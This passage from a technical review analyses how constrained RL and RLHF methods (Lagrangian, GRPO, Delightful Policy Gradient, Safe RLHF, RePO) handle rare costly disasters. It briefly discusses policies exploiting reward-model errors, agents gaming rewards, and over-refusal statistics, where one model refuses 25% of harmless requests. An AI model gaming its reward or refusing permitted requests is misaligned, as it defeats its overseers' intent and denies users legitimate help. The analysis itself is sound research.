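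A disaster would then trigger a recovery step, but the trust region makes that step about as long as a reward step, so a cost of a million would have the same effect as a cost of 1,000. CRPO behaves the same way if it estimates cost from the current batch and takes steps of fixed length. With 1,000 episodes per batch, its upward and downward steps balance when half the batches contain a disaster, at p = 0.69. This balance point is the same for every threshold below 1.

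This problem did not arise in the published experiments, because their costs were frequent. Achiam and colleagues trained the humanoid on batches of about 50 episodes and allowed a cost of up to 10 per episode. If the only cost had come from a disaster that happened once in 1,000 episodes, about 95% of the batches would have contained no disasters.

### Can critics and stored data fill the gap?

An algorithm can also use a critic trained on earlier batches. The critic can predict a cost for the shortcut even when the latest trips went well, so the cost gradient is no longer zero. The theory behind CRPO uses critics like this, and Zhou and colleagues' method depends on one. For the original shortcut, one disaster in the critic's training data is enough to get the direction right, because the direction depends only on the shortcut having a higher predicted cost than the safe route.

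However, the critic has to predict the cost of each action, and CPO's cost critic, like PPO-Lagrangian's, is only a baseline. A batch without a disaster therefore still gives a cost gradient of zero on average. BSPG combines a critic with the measured costs to estimate the distance from the limit, but in episodes with one decision the critic's contributions cancel exactly, leaving the batch's average cost minus d.

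With two shortcuts, the direction also depends on their relative risk. If the critic's data include a disaster on the first shortcut and none on the second, the projected step is (0, 0.75), which still raises the true cost three quarters as much as the unprojected step. Checking whether the policy meets the limit takes even more data. If a critic averaged 10,000 stored trips by the shortcut, its cost estimate would typically be off by about 32%.

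Stored trips stay valid in these examples because the risk of a shortcut never changes. In longer tasks, the future cost of an action depends on what the policy does next, so old records go out of date as the policy improves. The environment can change too. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods under such changes, including on simulated robots that repeatedly lost and regained a leg. The methods generally failed to stay within the cost limits while remembering earlier skills.

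### Comparison with a Lagrangian step

A Lagrangian step, g_r − λg_c, also combines the reward and cost gradients, but λ comes from earlier batches and changes slowly. When both gradients are accurate, this delay is a drawback because CPO or a projection can find a suitable weight at once. When disasters are rare, the delay helps because the sampled steps average to the correct step for a given λ, as long as λ does not depend on the current batch. Projection lacks this property because its weight is a ratio computed from the same batch's noisy gradients.

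The drawback is much more noise. At λ = 2 and 100 episodes per batch, one disaster on the two shortcuts changes each parameter's gradient by about 10, when the correct values are −0.25 and 0.25. Fixed-length steps prevent these jumps, but the update from a batch with a disaster is then no larger than any other, so it can't offset the updates from all the batches without one. Lagrangian methods have the same problem if they rescale every step to fit a trust region, as the Lagrangian baseline in Achiam and colleagues' experiments did.

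## Reweighting individual samples in the gradient

Projection and similar methods choose one direction for the whole batch. An algorithm can also change how much each sampled action counts. Every method in this section makes an update of the form

Δθ ∝ average of ω ∇log π(a | s),

and the methods differ only in the weight ω. In REINFORCE with a baseline, ω is the advantage U, so a disaster counts in proportion to its size. Many of the alternatives shrink the extreme samples. That works well when the extremes are mostly noise, but in the shortcut example the rare extreme samples carry all the information about cost.

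The weights are easy to compare on that example. Suppose the score is the reward minus twice the cost and the agent takes the shortcut half the time. The average score is then 0.5. With this exact value as the baseline, the advantage is +0.5 for the safe route, +1.5 for a shortcut that ends well and −1,998.5 for a disaster. Suppose also that the policy has a separate number, or logit, for each route, and that the gap between the two logits determines p. At p = 0.5, a trip by the shortcut with weight ω changes the gap by ω, and a trip by the safe route changes it by −ω. The average change under REINFORCE is

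0.4995 × 1.5 − 0.0005 × 1,998.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5,

which makes the shortcut less likely. (The gradient was −0.25 in earlier sections because the policy had a single parameter. Here two logits move in opposite directions.)

A simple way to stabilise training is to clip every advantage to a range such as −10 to 10. This leaves the advantages of uneventful trips unchanged but reduces the disaster's from −1,998.5 to −10. The average change in the gap becomes +0.49, so training now favours the shortcut, however many episodes the agent runs. The lower limit would have to be about −1,000 or below for the average update to favour the safe route again.

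PPO clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies. This ratio is 1 on the first gradient step after a new batch, so clipping has no effect on that step. On later steps, a sample with a disastrous outcome stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio falls to the lower bound, however bad the outcome was.

### Group normalisation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used method for training language models. It does without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and the advantage of each answer is

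A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose G − 1 answers have the same score and one scores lower by L. The group mean is L/G below the common score, and the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. The bad answer is L(G − 1)/G below the mean, so its advantage is

−[L(G − 1)/G] / [L√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1).

Normalisation cancels the size of the loss, L. In a group of eight with one bad answer, that answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether its loss is one unit or a million. For scores of 0 and 1, *TRiMS* (2026) gives the general formula for the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct answers out of G. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which changes the bad answer's advantage to −2.47, again for any L. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of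 two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores.

Normalisation also enlarges small differences. If four of eight trips take the shortcut and none ends in disaster, the scores of 2 and 1 become advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the shortcut scored only 1.001. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents that seldom succeeded at long tasks. A tiny extra reward accounted for most of the variation within groups, and dividing by the standard deviation alone was enough to make training collapse.

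The two effects together reverse the update on the shortcut. With groups of eight and p = 0.5, only 0.4% of groups contain a disaster, and each of those shifts the policy slightly towards the safe route. The average change in the logit gap is +0.92, and a larger penalty for disasters would barely change it.

Increasing the cost weight λ may not help either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that any multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt scales both the centred rewards and their standard deviation. If all eight trips take the shortcut and one ends in disaster, the scores differ only in cost, so doubling λ doubles both quantities and leaves every advantage unchanged.

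Very large groups solve the problem. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that as a group grows, GRPO's update approaches the ordinary policy-gradient direction, up to a positive scale factor. But the group has to be large enough to contain several disasters. In the shortcut example, the average update still favours the shortcut with groups of 8,000, but the safe route with groups of 10,000.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This gives an average change of −0.44 on the shortcut, which is 7/8 of the REINFORCE value. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular variants by how they treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO drops groups in which it is zero.

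Whether removing the division improves training depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both quality and diversity when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Removing it can do harm when there are several rewards at once. In *GDPO* (2026), a small language model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Its output had the right format 76% of the time under GRPO, 0% without the division, and 81% when each reward was normalised separately.

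*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to cost limits. It argues that adding multiplier-weighted costs to the reward before normalising distorts the trade-off between them. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests this method on simulated clinical decisions, describes the fix as normalising reward and costs separately, then combining them using the current multipliers. The multiplier λ then has a consistent effect, but normalisation still cancels the size of the cost. A single disaster among eight trips has a cost advantage of 2.65, however large its cost. With groups of eight, λ would have to exceed about 700 before the average update turned against the shortcut. A Lagrangian method could eventually raise λ that far, because it adjusts λ using measured costs instead of normalised ones.

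*TRiMS* instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, to stop groups with a single success from dominating the update. For the shortcut, the batch as a whole then needs to contain roughly 10,000 episodes, but each group does not.

### The Delightful Policy Gradient

None of these weights depends on how likely the action was. The Delightful Policy Gradient (DG), which Osband introduced in 2026, multiplies each advantage by a gate that does:

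ω = σ(Uℓ/η) U, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here ℓ is the surprisal, and Osband names the product Uℓ "delight". The temperature η sets how sharply the gate reacts, and Osband uses η = 1 throughout. As η grows, the gate approaches ½ for every sample, which is equivalent to REINFORCE with half the step size. As η approaches zero, the gate becomes a switch that keeps only samples with a positive advantage.

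For an action with probability 0.01, the gate is 0.99 if the advantage is +1 and 0.01 if it is −1. For an action with probability 0.9, the two values are 0.53 and 0.47. DG therefore keeps nearly all of the gradient from rare successes and very little from rare failures. Osband argues that a policy already avoids an action it seldom takes, so lowering its probability further achieves little. A rare success reveals a good action that the policy seldom takes, and making that action more likely also produces more samples to learn from.

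Two propositions support this. The first concerns a one-step problem with one correct action and several equally likely wrong ones. Samples of wrong actions push the update partly sideways, and this effect cancels only over many samples. DG keeps the average direction and multiplies the sideways variance by the square of the gate on wrong actions. With 100 actions and a policy that is right half the time, DG removes about 96% of the remaining misalignment with the true gradient. The benefit vanishes as batches grow because the ordinary estimate also becomes accurate.

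The second proposition holds even with unlimited data. When one network handles many separate problems, the ordinary gradient weights each problem by the probability p that the policy solves it, so easy problems dominate. Supervised training with known answers would weight them equally. DG's weights lie in between. For two problems with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the ratio of the weights is 9 to 1 under the ordinary gradient and about 5 to 1 under DG.

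Both propositions assume that the same action in the same situation always gives the same reward. This covers rare actions but excludes rare outcomes.

### Tests of the gate

Osband first tested DG on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network guessed a digit and received feedback only on whether the guess was right. DG closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and supervised training. It also beat the ordinary policy gradient when that method used the exact gradient, so reduced noise cannot explain the whole gain.

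In a second task, a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) had to reverse a sequence of symbols. DG made fewer errors than REINFORCE, PPO and PMPO (a method that weights samples by advantage alone), and the gap widened as the sequences got longer. On 28 simulated control tasks with three runs each, DG did at least as well as the best other method on most tasks and was never the worst. PPO failed completely at making a humanoid run, and REINFORCE failed at making a one-legged robot hop.

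*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) studies training on data from outdated or faulty copies of the policy, which can occur in large training systems. On MNIST, with data from a policy 1,000 updates old, REINFORCE had a 90% error rate. Correcting for the age of the data with exact importance weights reduced this to about 8%, and DG reached 2% without any correction.

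Osband tested other faults on the reversal task. In one test, a bug replaced 0.3% of the outputs with zeros. DG reached a low error rate, while every other method's error stayed above 10%. When Osband combined four kinds of fault, DG learned to reverse sequences of about 13 symbols, compared with 8 for PMPO and 5 for PPO.

These results show why suppressing rare failures can be useful. The buggy outputs were improbable under the current policy, scored badly, and contained nothing worth learning. The friction study proves that a gate based only on the action's probability cannot separate rare successes from rare failures, which is why DG also uses the sign of the advantage. But a real disaster caused by a rare action would also be improbable and score badly, so neither quantity would let the gate distinguish it from a harmless bug.

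### What the gate does to a disaster

For a negative advantage, the gate is at most p^(|U|/η), as the friction study proves. This bound falls exponentially with the size of the loss, while the advantage itself grows only in proportion. A larger disaster can therefore have a smaller effect on the policy. At p = 0.5 and η = 1, the effect peaks at a loss of about 1.8:

| Size of the negative advantage | Gate | Effect on the logit gap |
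|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −0.01 |
| 1,998.5 | about 10^(−602) | practically zero |

For the shortcut, this reverses the average update. The following is a derivation from DG's formula, not an experimental result. It uses the same settings as before, with η = 1, the exact baseline and the score of each sampled episode:

| Episode | Probability | Advantage | Gate | Ordinary contribution | Gated contribution |
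|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.59 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Shortcut, no disaster | 0.4995 | +1.5 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.55 |
| Shortcut, disaster | 0.0005 | −1,998.5 | practically zero | −1.00 | practically zero |
| Average change in the gap | | | | −0.50 | +0.41 |

More data would not correct this, because +0.41 is the average over infinitely many episodes. If the agent followed the average update, p would rise and settle at about 0.997, even though the best policy never takes the shortcut. The gate lets through part of the signal from disasters only at that point, because the shortcut is then almost certain and its surprisal is low enough.

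The gated weight can also be written as

ω = ½U + ½|U| tanh(|U|ℓ/(2η)).

The first term is half the ordinary advantage. The second is a bonus that is never negative and grows with the size of the advantage, whether the outcome was good or bad. For a disaster, the two terms cancel almost exactly. The gate therefore tends to favour actions whose outcomes vary more by chance.

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes the corresponding problem for rare wins. In its example, one action always pays $1, and a slot machine pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of $0.50. If the policy seldom plays the machine, a win has high surprisal and a large advantage, so it looks like a discovery. Osband notes that no statistic computed from a single sample's reward and probability can distinguish a lucky draw from a real breakthrough. Applying the same formula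 to this example at p = 0.5 changes the average update from −0.25 to +0.04, which favours the machine.

An experiment on MNIST confirmed the weakness. Osband added random noise to the reward whenever the network guessed zero. DG did better than the ordinary gradient while the noise was small, but its performance collapsed when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 1, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong guess. The ordinary gradient's performance declined gradually as the noise grew.

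The same paper proposes saving computation by skipping the gradient calculation for samples with low delight. On MNIST, keeping only 3% of the samples gave nearly the same results as full DG. According to an appendix, however, rare catastrophic failures may provide useful evidence that this filter discards.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the gate on a task with a separate cost or a cost limit. The sign reversal on the shortcut is therefore a prediction, and checking it with a training run would take little compute.

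Rare actions are less of a problem. Suppose a policy takes the altered shortcut, which has a cost of 1,000 on every trip, once in 1,000 episodes. The gate removes almost all the signal from the disastrous trips, but the safe route then has a positive advantage, so the update makes that route more likely and the shortcut less likely. This update is in the right direction but about 2,000 times weaker than the ordinary one.

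### Does convergence theory answer the objection?

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) bases a convergence proof on this indirect route to safety. It studies policies that have come to choose a wrong action almost every time. The ordinary gradient can take exponentially long to leave such a state, because actions that are worse still pull down the average score and make the wrong action look good by comparison. In one example with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy began with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action. The ordinary gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape, and DG was much faster.

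Mei and Osband prove that DG converges to the best policy in problems with a finite number of states and actions, provided that every state has its own parameters. Failures can have little weight in such problems because whenever one action is worse than average, another action with positive probability is better than average, and raising the probability of the better action lowers the probabilities of the rest.

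The proof uses exact expected advantages, and with those DG also updates the shortcut in the right direction. The shortcut's expected advantage is −0.5 on every trip, whether or not the trip ends in disaster, so the gate is 0.41 and the average change in the gap is −0.25. The sign reversal comes from applying the gate to individual outcomes instead of their average.

A critic that predicts the score of each action could supply that average, but only after some disasters had appeared in its training data. Using a critic only as a baseline would not help, because the calculation above already uses the exact baseline.

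Exact advantages are not enough when states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with two equally likely states and one parameter that sets the probability p of a certain action in both. The action's reward is 10 in one state and −100 in the other. Its average reward is −45, so the best policy never takes it, and the ordinary gradient drives p to zero.

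At zero temperature, the gate keeps only samples with positive advantages. Taking the action where it gains reward has an advantage of 10(1 − p), and declining it where it loses reward has an advantage of 100p. These are equal at p = 1/11, where the policy stops improving. At η = 1, Mei and Osband found a similar stopping point at p of about 0.116, where the agent still loses about 5 per episode.

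At zero temperature, the same balance with a loss of L instead of 100 gives a resting point of 10/(10 + L). As L grows, the agent takes the action less often, but the harm it causes stays close to 5 per episode.

Mei and Osband present this as a limit of their theorem and do not conclude that DG fails with neural networks in general. In another MNIST test, they first trained a shared network to give the same wrong digit for every image. DG recovered equally well regardless of how long this pretraining lasted, while the ordinary gradient did worse after longer pretraining. But the test penalized every mistake equally, so no large loss in one situation had to outweigh small gains in another.

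### Scaling, clipping and other gates

The gate is not linear, so doubling all rewards changes the direction of the update. In the friction study, Osband recommends keeping advantages "of order one", and all rewards there lie between −1 and 1. The calculation above gives a disaster an advantage of −1,998.5, far outside this range, so it uses DG in a way that Osband advises against.

Rescaling the scores does help. If the designer divides them all by 2,000, a disaster has an advantage of about −1, and the average update at p = 0.5 favours the safe route again. But as the shortcut becomes less likely, its surprisal rises and the gate gives disasters less weight, so p stops falling at about one third. Dividing by 10,000 brings p down to about 0.4%, while dividing by only 100 leaves it at about 95%. The designer therefore needs to know before training roughly how bad a disaster can be, and to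 divide by much more than the number that would make its advantage −1.

Osband also warns of "false delight", apparent successes that come from luck, faulty grading or an agent gaming its reward. The suggested safeguards are clipping advantages, limiting surprisal, and correcting for outdated data when the original probabilities are known. These help with lucky wins but do little for rare losses. Clipping a disaster's advantage to −2 gives it nearly the strongest effect it can have under the gate at p = 0.5, but this changes the average update by only 0.0002. Limiting surprisal would restore the right sign only if the limit were below about 0.0006, which would practically switch the gate off.

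Two other changes look more promising for disasters. One is a gate based on the magnitude of delight, σ(|U|ℓ/η), which Osband suggests could retain evidence from failures, though it would bring back some sideways noise. In the shortcut example, this gate keeps the disaster at almost full weight and gives an average change of −0.59.

The second option is to gate only the reward and keep the ordinary Lagrangian cost term. On the shortcut, the gated reward term is +0.25 and the cost term is −1, for a total of −0.75. The sign is correct, but the gate has halved the reward term, so each unit of cost counts twice as much relative to reward as intended. A Lagrange multiplier could compensate by settling at a lower value. This option also seems to be untested, and it would have the same problem as Lagrangian methods with batches that contain no disaster.

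The table compares the weights on the same problem, again with p = 0.5 and a cost weight of 2. For the group methods, the weights on uneventful trips come from a group with four trips by each route and no disaster.

| Method | Safe route | Shortcut, no disaster | Disaster | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1,998.5 | −0.50 |
| Advantages clipped at ±10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −10 | +0.49 |
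| Exponential of the advantage | 1.6 | 4.5 | practically zero | +1.41 |
| Group mean only, groups of 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | about −1,750 | −0.44 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −1 | 1 | −2.65 | +0.92 |
| DG, sampled scores | 0.29 | 1.11 | practically zero | +0.41 |
| DG, exact expected advantages | 0.29 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Gate on magnitude | 0.29 | 1.11 | −1,998.5 | −0.59 |
| Gate on reward only | 0.79 | 1.29 | −1,998.7 | −0.75 |

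The exponential weight, which Osband lists among earlier methods, is always positive, so a disaster can fail to raise the shortcut's probability but can never directly lower it.

### Giving bad episodes more weight

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, weight samples in the opposite way to DG. Their method sorts the episodes in a batch from the lowest total reward to the highest and gives the low-ranked ones more weight. The episode with rank i out of N has a weight proportional to

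w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N),

where w′ is the slope of a function that the designer chooses. For their main "pessimistic" setting, w(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An episode at the 5th percentile then has a weight of about 2.0, one at the median 0.88 and one at the 95th percentile 0.39. CVaR is a special case, with a weight of zero above a cutoff.

These weights multiply the usual advantages, so a worse disaster still has a larger effect. In a very large batch from the half-and-half policy, disasters on the shortcut would count about five times as much as under REINFORCE. Unlike DG and GRPO, the method explicitly changes the objective, to an average that overweights bad outcomes. It is therefore as much a risk-measure method as a gradient-reshaping one.

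Markowitz and colleagues tested it on six Safety Gym tasks, with two kinds of robot, five runs per task and 30 episodes per batch. In the first set of tests, each harmful event subtracted a fixed amount from the reward. The pessimistic agents earned more total reward with fewer harmful events than PPO and a related method in five tasks, and a milder setting did the same in the sixth. Agents that gave more weight to their best episodes did worse.

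The second set added a cost limit, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. The limit was half the cost that an agent that ignores costs would incur. The pessimistic agents earned more reward than all the other constrained methods in every task, at the same cost. Training took 16% longer than with PPO, partly because the method can only rank complete episodes.

Markowitz and colleagues give two reasons for the gains. Emphasising bad episodes kept the policies more random, so they explored more, and it focused learning on whatever the agent currently did worst. Exploration cannot fully explain the gains, because one competing method's policies stayed even more random but received less reward.

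Differences between the tasks may explain Osband's seemingly opposite result, that paying less attention to failures improved learning. In Osband's MNIST and sequence tests, success was well defined and the policy learned little from most failures. In Safety Gym, the layout of goals and hazards changes at random, and a bad episode often reveals a situation that the robot handles poorly. Neither set of experiments included a disaster as rare as the one on the shortcut.

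Ranking also depends on what the batch contains. With 30 episodes per batch from the half-and-half policy, only 1.5% of batches include a disaster. In almost all the others, the lowest-ranked episodes are the safe-route trips, because they score 1 instead of 2. The extra weight then goes to the episodes in which the agent chose correctly.

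## Language models trained with a separate cost signal

The constrained problem applies to language models with few changes. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the finished answer is the episode. If the model works as an agent, the episode is its whole run. *GPAgentBench-2K*, for instance, treats the care of one simulated patient as an episode with two costs, one for safety and one for the expense of diagnosis. Few tasks have a ready-made score, so developers usually train one model to score helpfulness (the reward) and another to score harm (the cost). They also penalise the policy for moving far from the original model, because it can otherwise learn to exploit errors in the scores.

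Language models are easier to handle than the shortcut example in one respect. A given answer to a given prompt is always the same text, so a harmful answer is a rare action rather than a rare outcome. Developers can make harmful answers more frequent by sampling from a different model, without a simulator that controls chance. Rare prompts are harder to handle because users choose them. Agents have the same problem as the shortcut example, because a command that is harmless on most computers may delete important files on one in a thousand.

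### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. Each round of their method had four steps:

1. Crowdworkers checked answers against 14 categories of harm and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
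2. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier trained the chatbot to earn reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.
4. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest chatbot and added the prompts that produced harmful answers to the data.

Suppose crowdworkers judged answer y₁ more harmful than answer y₂. The cost model gives each answer a score C, and its training loss for the pair is

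−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so σ(C) acts as a predicted probability of harm. A score of 5 corresponds to 99.3%, and a score of −10 to 0.005%.

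The score therefore measures how clearly an answer is harmful, not how much damage it would do. Worse answers score higher, but the gap depends on how consistently people rank one answer as worse than another. An answer that could cause a million times as much harm would not score a million times higher, so someone still has to supply the size of the harm.

Dai and colleagues began with the strictest goal, C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average value of C.

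Training started from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. On a test set focused on safety-related prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters' preferences imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Seven versions trained with fixed penalties, ranging from 0.01 to 100, all balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well. Crowdworkers also agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when asked for one overall preference (62%).

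The harm figures show how often failures actually occurred, which makes them more informative than average scores. But 2.45% is about one answer in 41, so the test measured common failures and provides little evidence about rare ones.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Because safe answers have negative costs, they can cancel out harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, although its second answer is harmful. If safe answers scored −10 and harmful ones 20, a third of all answers could be harmful. The model could also make its refusals even more clearly harmless, which would protect nobody but would lower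 the average cost and allow more harmful answers within the limit.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) counts only violations. It replaces the average of C in the Lagrangian with the average of max(C, 0), so a safe answer contributes zero however safe it is. Each training step splits the batch into safe and harmful answers, then optimizes only reward on the safe ones and balances reward against cost on the harmful ones. The multiplier λ rises with every violation, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

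Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
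| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The fifth row shows this compensation, with an average cost far below zero even though nearly a quarter of the answers are harmful by the cost model's standard. RePO reduced the share of harmful answers on both models and slightly raised the helpfulness score, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. These results, too, measure how often common failures occur.

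RePO would change less in the shortcut example. No episode there has a negative cost, so max(C, 0) equals C, and the method amounts to a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero. The practical algorithm also caps the penalty. It divides the objective for harmful answers by 1 + λ but leaves the objective for safe answers undivided, so one unit of cost never counts for more than one unit of reward, apart from two fixed scaling factors. At that maximum weight the routes tie, so the designer would have to scale up the costs by hand, which is another way of choosing a fixed penalty.

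*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages the costs before applying the cut-off, so its penalty is zero whenever the average cost is within the limit. It argues that enforcing safety on every answer would mean chasing the single worst violation, which makes training brittle. That objection is fair for a true worst-case limit, but RePO averages the violations instead of looking for the largest. Averaging the costs first also lets safe answers offset harmful ones again. A third option, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

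### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF offers no assurance that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts that they keep out of training. From n answers, the program calculates an upper bound on the true average cost,

sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation)/√n,

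where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted error rate. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. Training aims at a stricter version of the limit, so that the model is likely to pass.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials on the smallest, with a permitted error rate of 10%, every resulting model passed and none was found to exceed the limit. Thirty successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it. In single runs at five progressively tighter limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two tightest. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

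The guarantee covers only the average of the learned cost, and only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release. They also drop the two loss terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from safe answers at zero. Without these terms, adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a limit of zero need not match the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

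Rare disasters also violate the test's main assumption, that the sample mean is roughly normal. With a limit of 0.5 and a test of 1,000 episodes, an agent that always takes the shortcut would pass 37% of the time instead of the permitted 10%, because that share of tests would contain no disaster. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative bound. It holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but using it requires knowing the largest possible cost. With that bound, even an agent that never took the shortcut would need about 4.6 million test episodes to pass.

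### Cost limits in group-based training

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* normalises reward and costs separately. Its costs are 0 or 1, so a cost limit is the permitted violation rate.

The largest test used a driving model with 3 billion parameters and three rules: cause no collisions, stay on the road and keep to the right direction. Each rule had a target of 99% compliance. On difficult real scenes, the model avoided collisions 95.7% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised the rate at which it stayed on the road from 78.9% to 92.8%. On synthetic scenes that required it to correct its course, it avoided collisions 85.3% of the time and stayed on the road 83.0% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions in both tests but left the road more often. A stricter design, which gave zero reward for any episode with a violation, lowered the model's overall score from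 0.65 before training to 0.61, while the constrained method raised it to 0.77. The experiment measured how often violations occurred, but even its 1% limit is ten times the disaster rate of an agent that always takes the shortcut.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applied the same method to a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Separate limits capped the share of harmful requests it could assist with and the share of harmless requests it could refuse at 10% each. An existing 4-billion-parameter model supplied the scores.

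Such a scorer ranks the answers within a group, and its average determines whether the algorithm raises λ. The average can be wrong even when the ranking is good. If the average is too high by b and λ settles between its bounds, the true rate settles at the limit minus b. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, although the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. This pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

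Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled answers from training, then used the corrected scores in the penalty and to update λ. On 1,037 prompts designed to elicit harm, averaged over three runs, the model gave harmful help 8.9% of the time without limits, 7.6% with limits based on uncorrected scores and 4.8% with limits based on corrected ones. On a benchmark not used in training, the rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. When Han deliberately introduced the opposite error, lowering another scorer's values without changing their order, λ fell to zero and the limit on harm had no effect.

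Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without further training, reduced harmful help to 5.0%. But the instructed model refused 25% of harmless requests, compared with 4% for the model trained with a cost signal.

### When the cost model misses rare harms

Han's correction works for a harm that occurs in several percent of answers. If it is fitted to 200 labelled answers, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. After correction, the scorer's average was still off by about one percentage point, which is ten times the rate of such a harm.

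False alarms cause a related problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, and the cost model flags every disastrous answer but also 1% of harmless ones. It then flags about 1.1% of answers, and only one in 11 of those is disastrous. Removing every disaster would lower the flagged rate only from 1.1% to 1.0%, so a limit on that rate would mostly restrict harmless answers that look suspicious. If the cost model instead fails to flag the disasters, the policy can meet any limit without changing its behaviour.

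The cost model probably makes more errors on rare cases, because its training data contains few of them and because training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly and the cost model wrongly rates as safe. Dai and colleagues reported that their cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only 84.5% in the second, when the data included prompts from attacks on the chatbot. The test data also changed in other ways, so the drop is only weak evidence of more errors on rare cases. The gap between the cost model and GPT-4 in the RePO results is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts.

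One advantage of a learned cost model over the critics in earlier sections is that it evaluates the text itself, so it may recognise a harmful answer that the policy has never given, if its training data includes similar answers from other models or people. A critic for the shortcut has no comparable data to learn from. Still, constraining the learned score limits harm only to the extent that the score tracks it, and the most severe cases are the hardest to check.

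### Training on the worst answers

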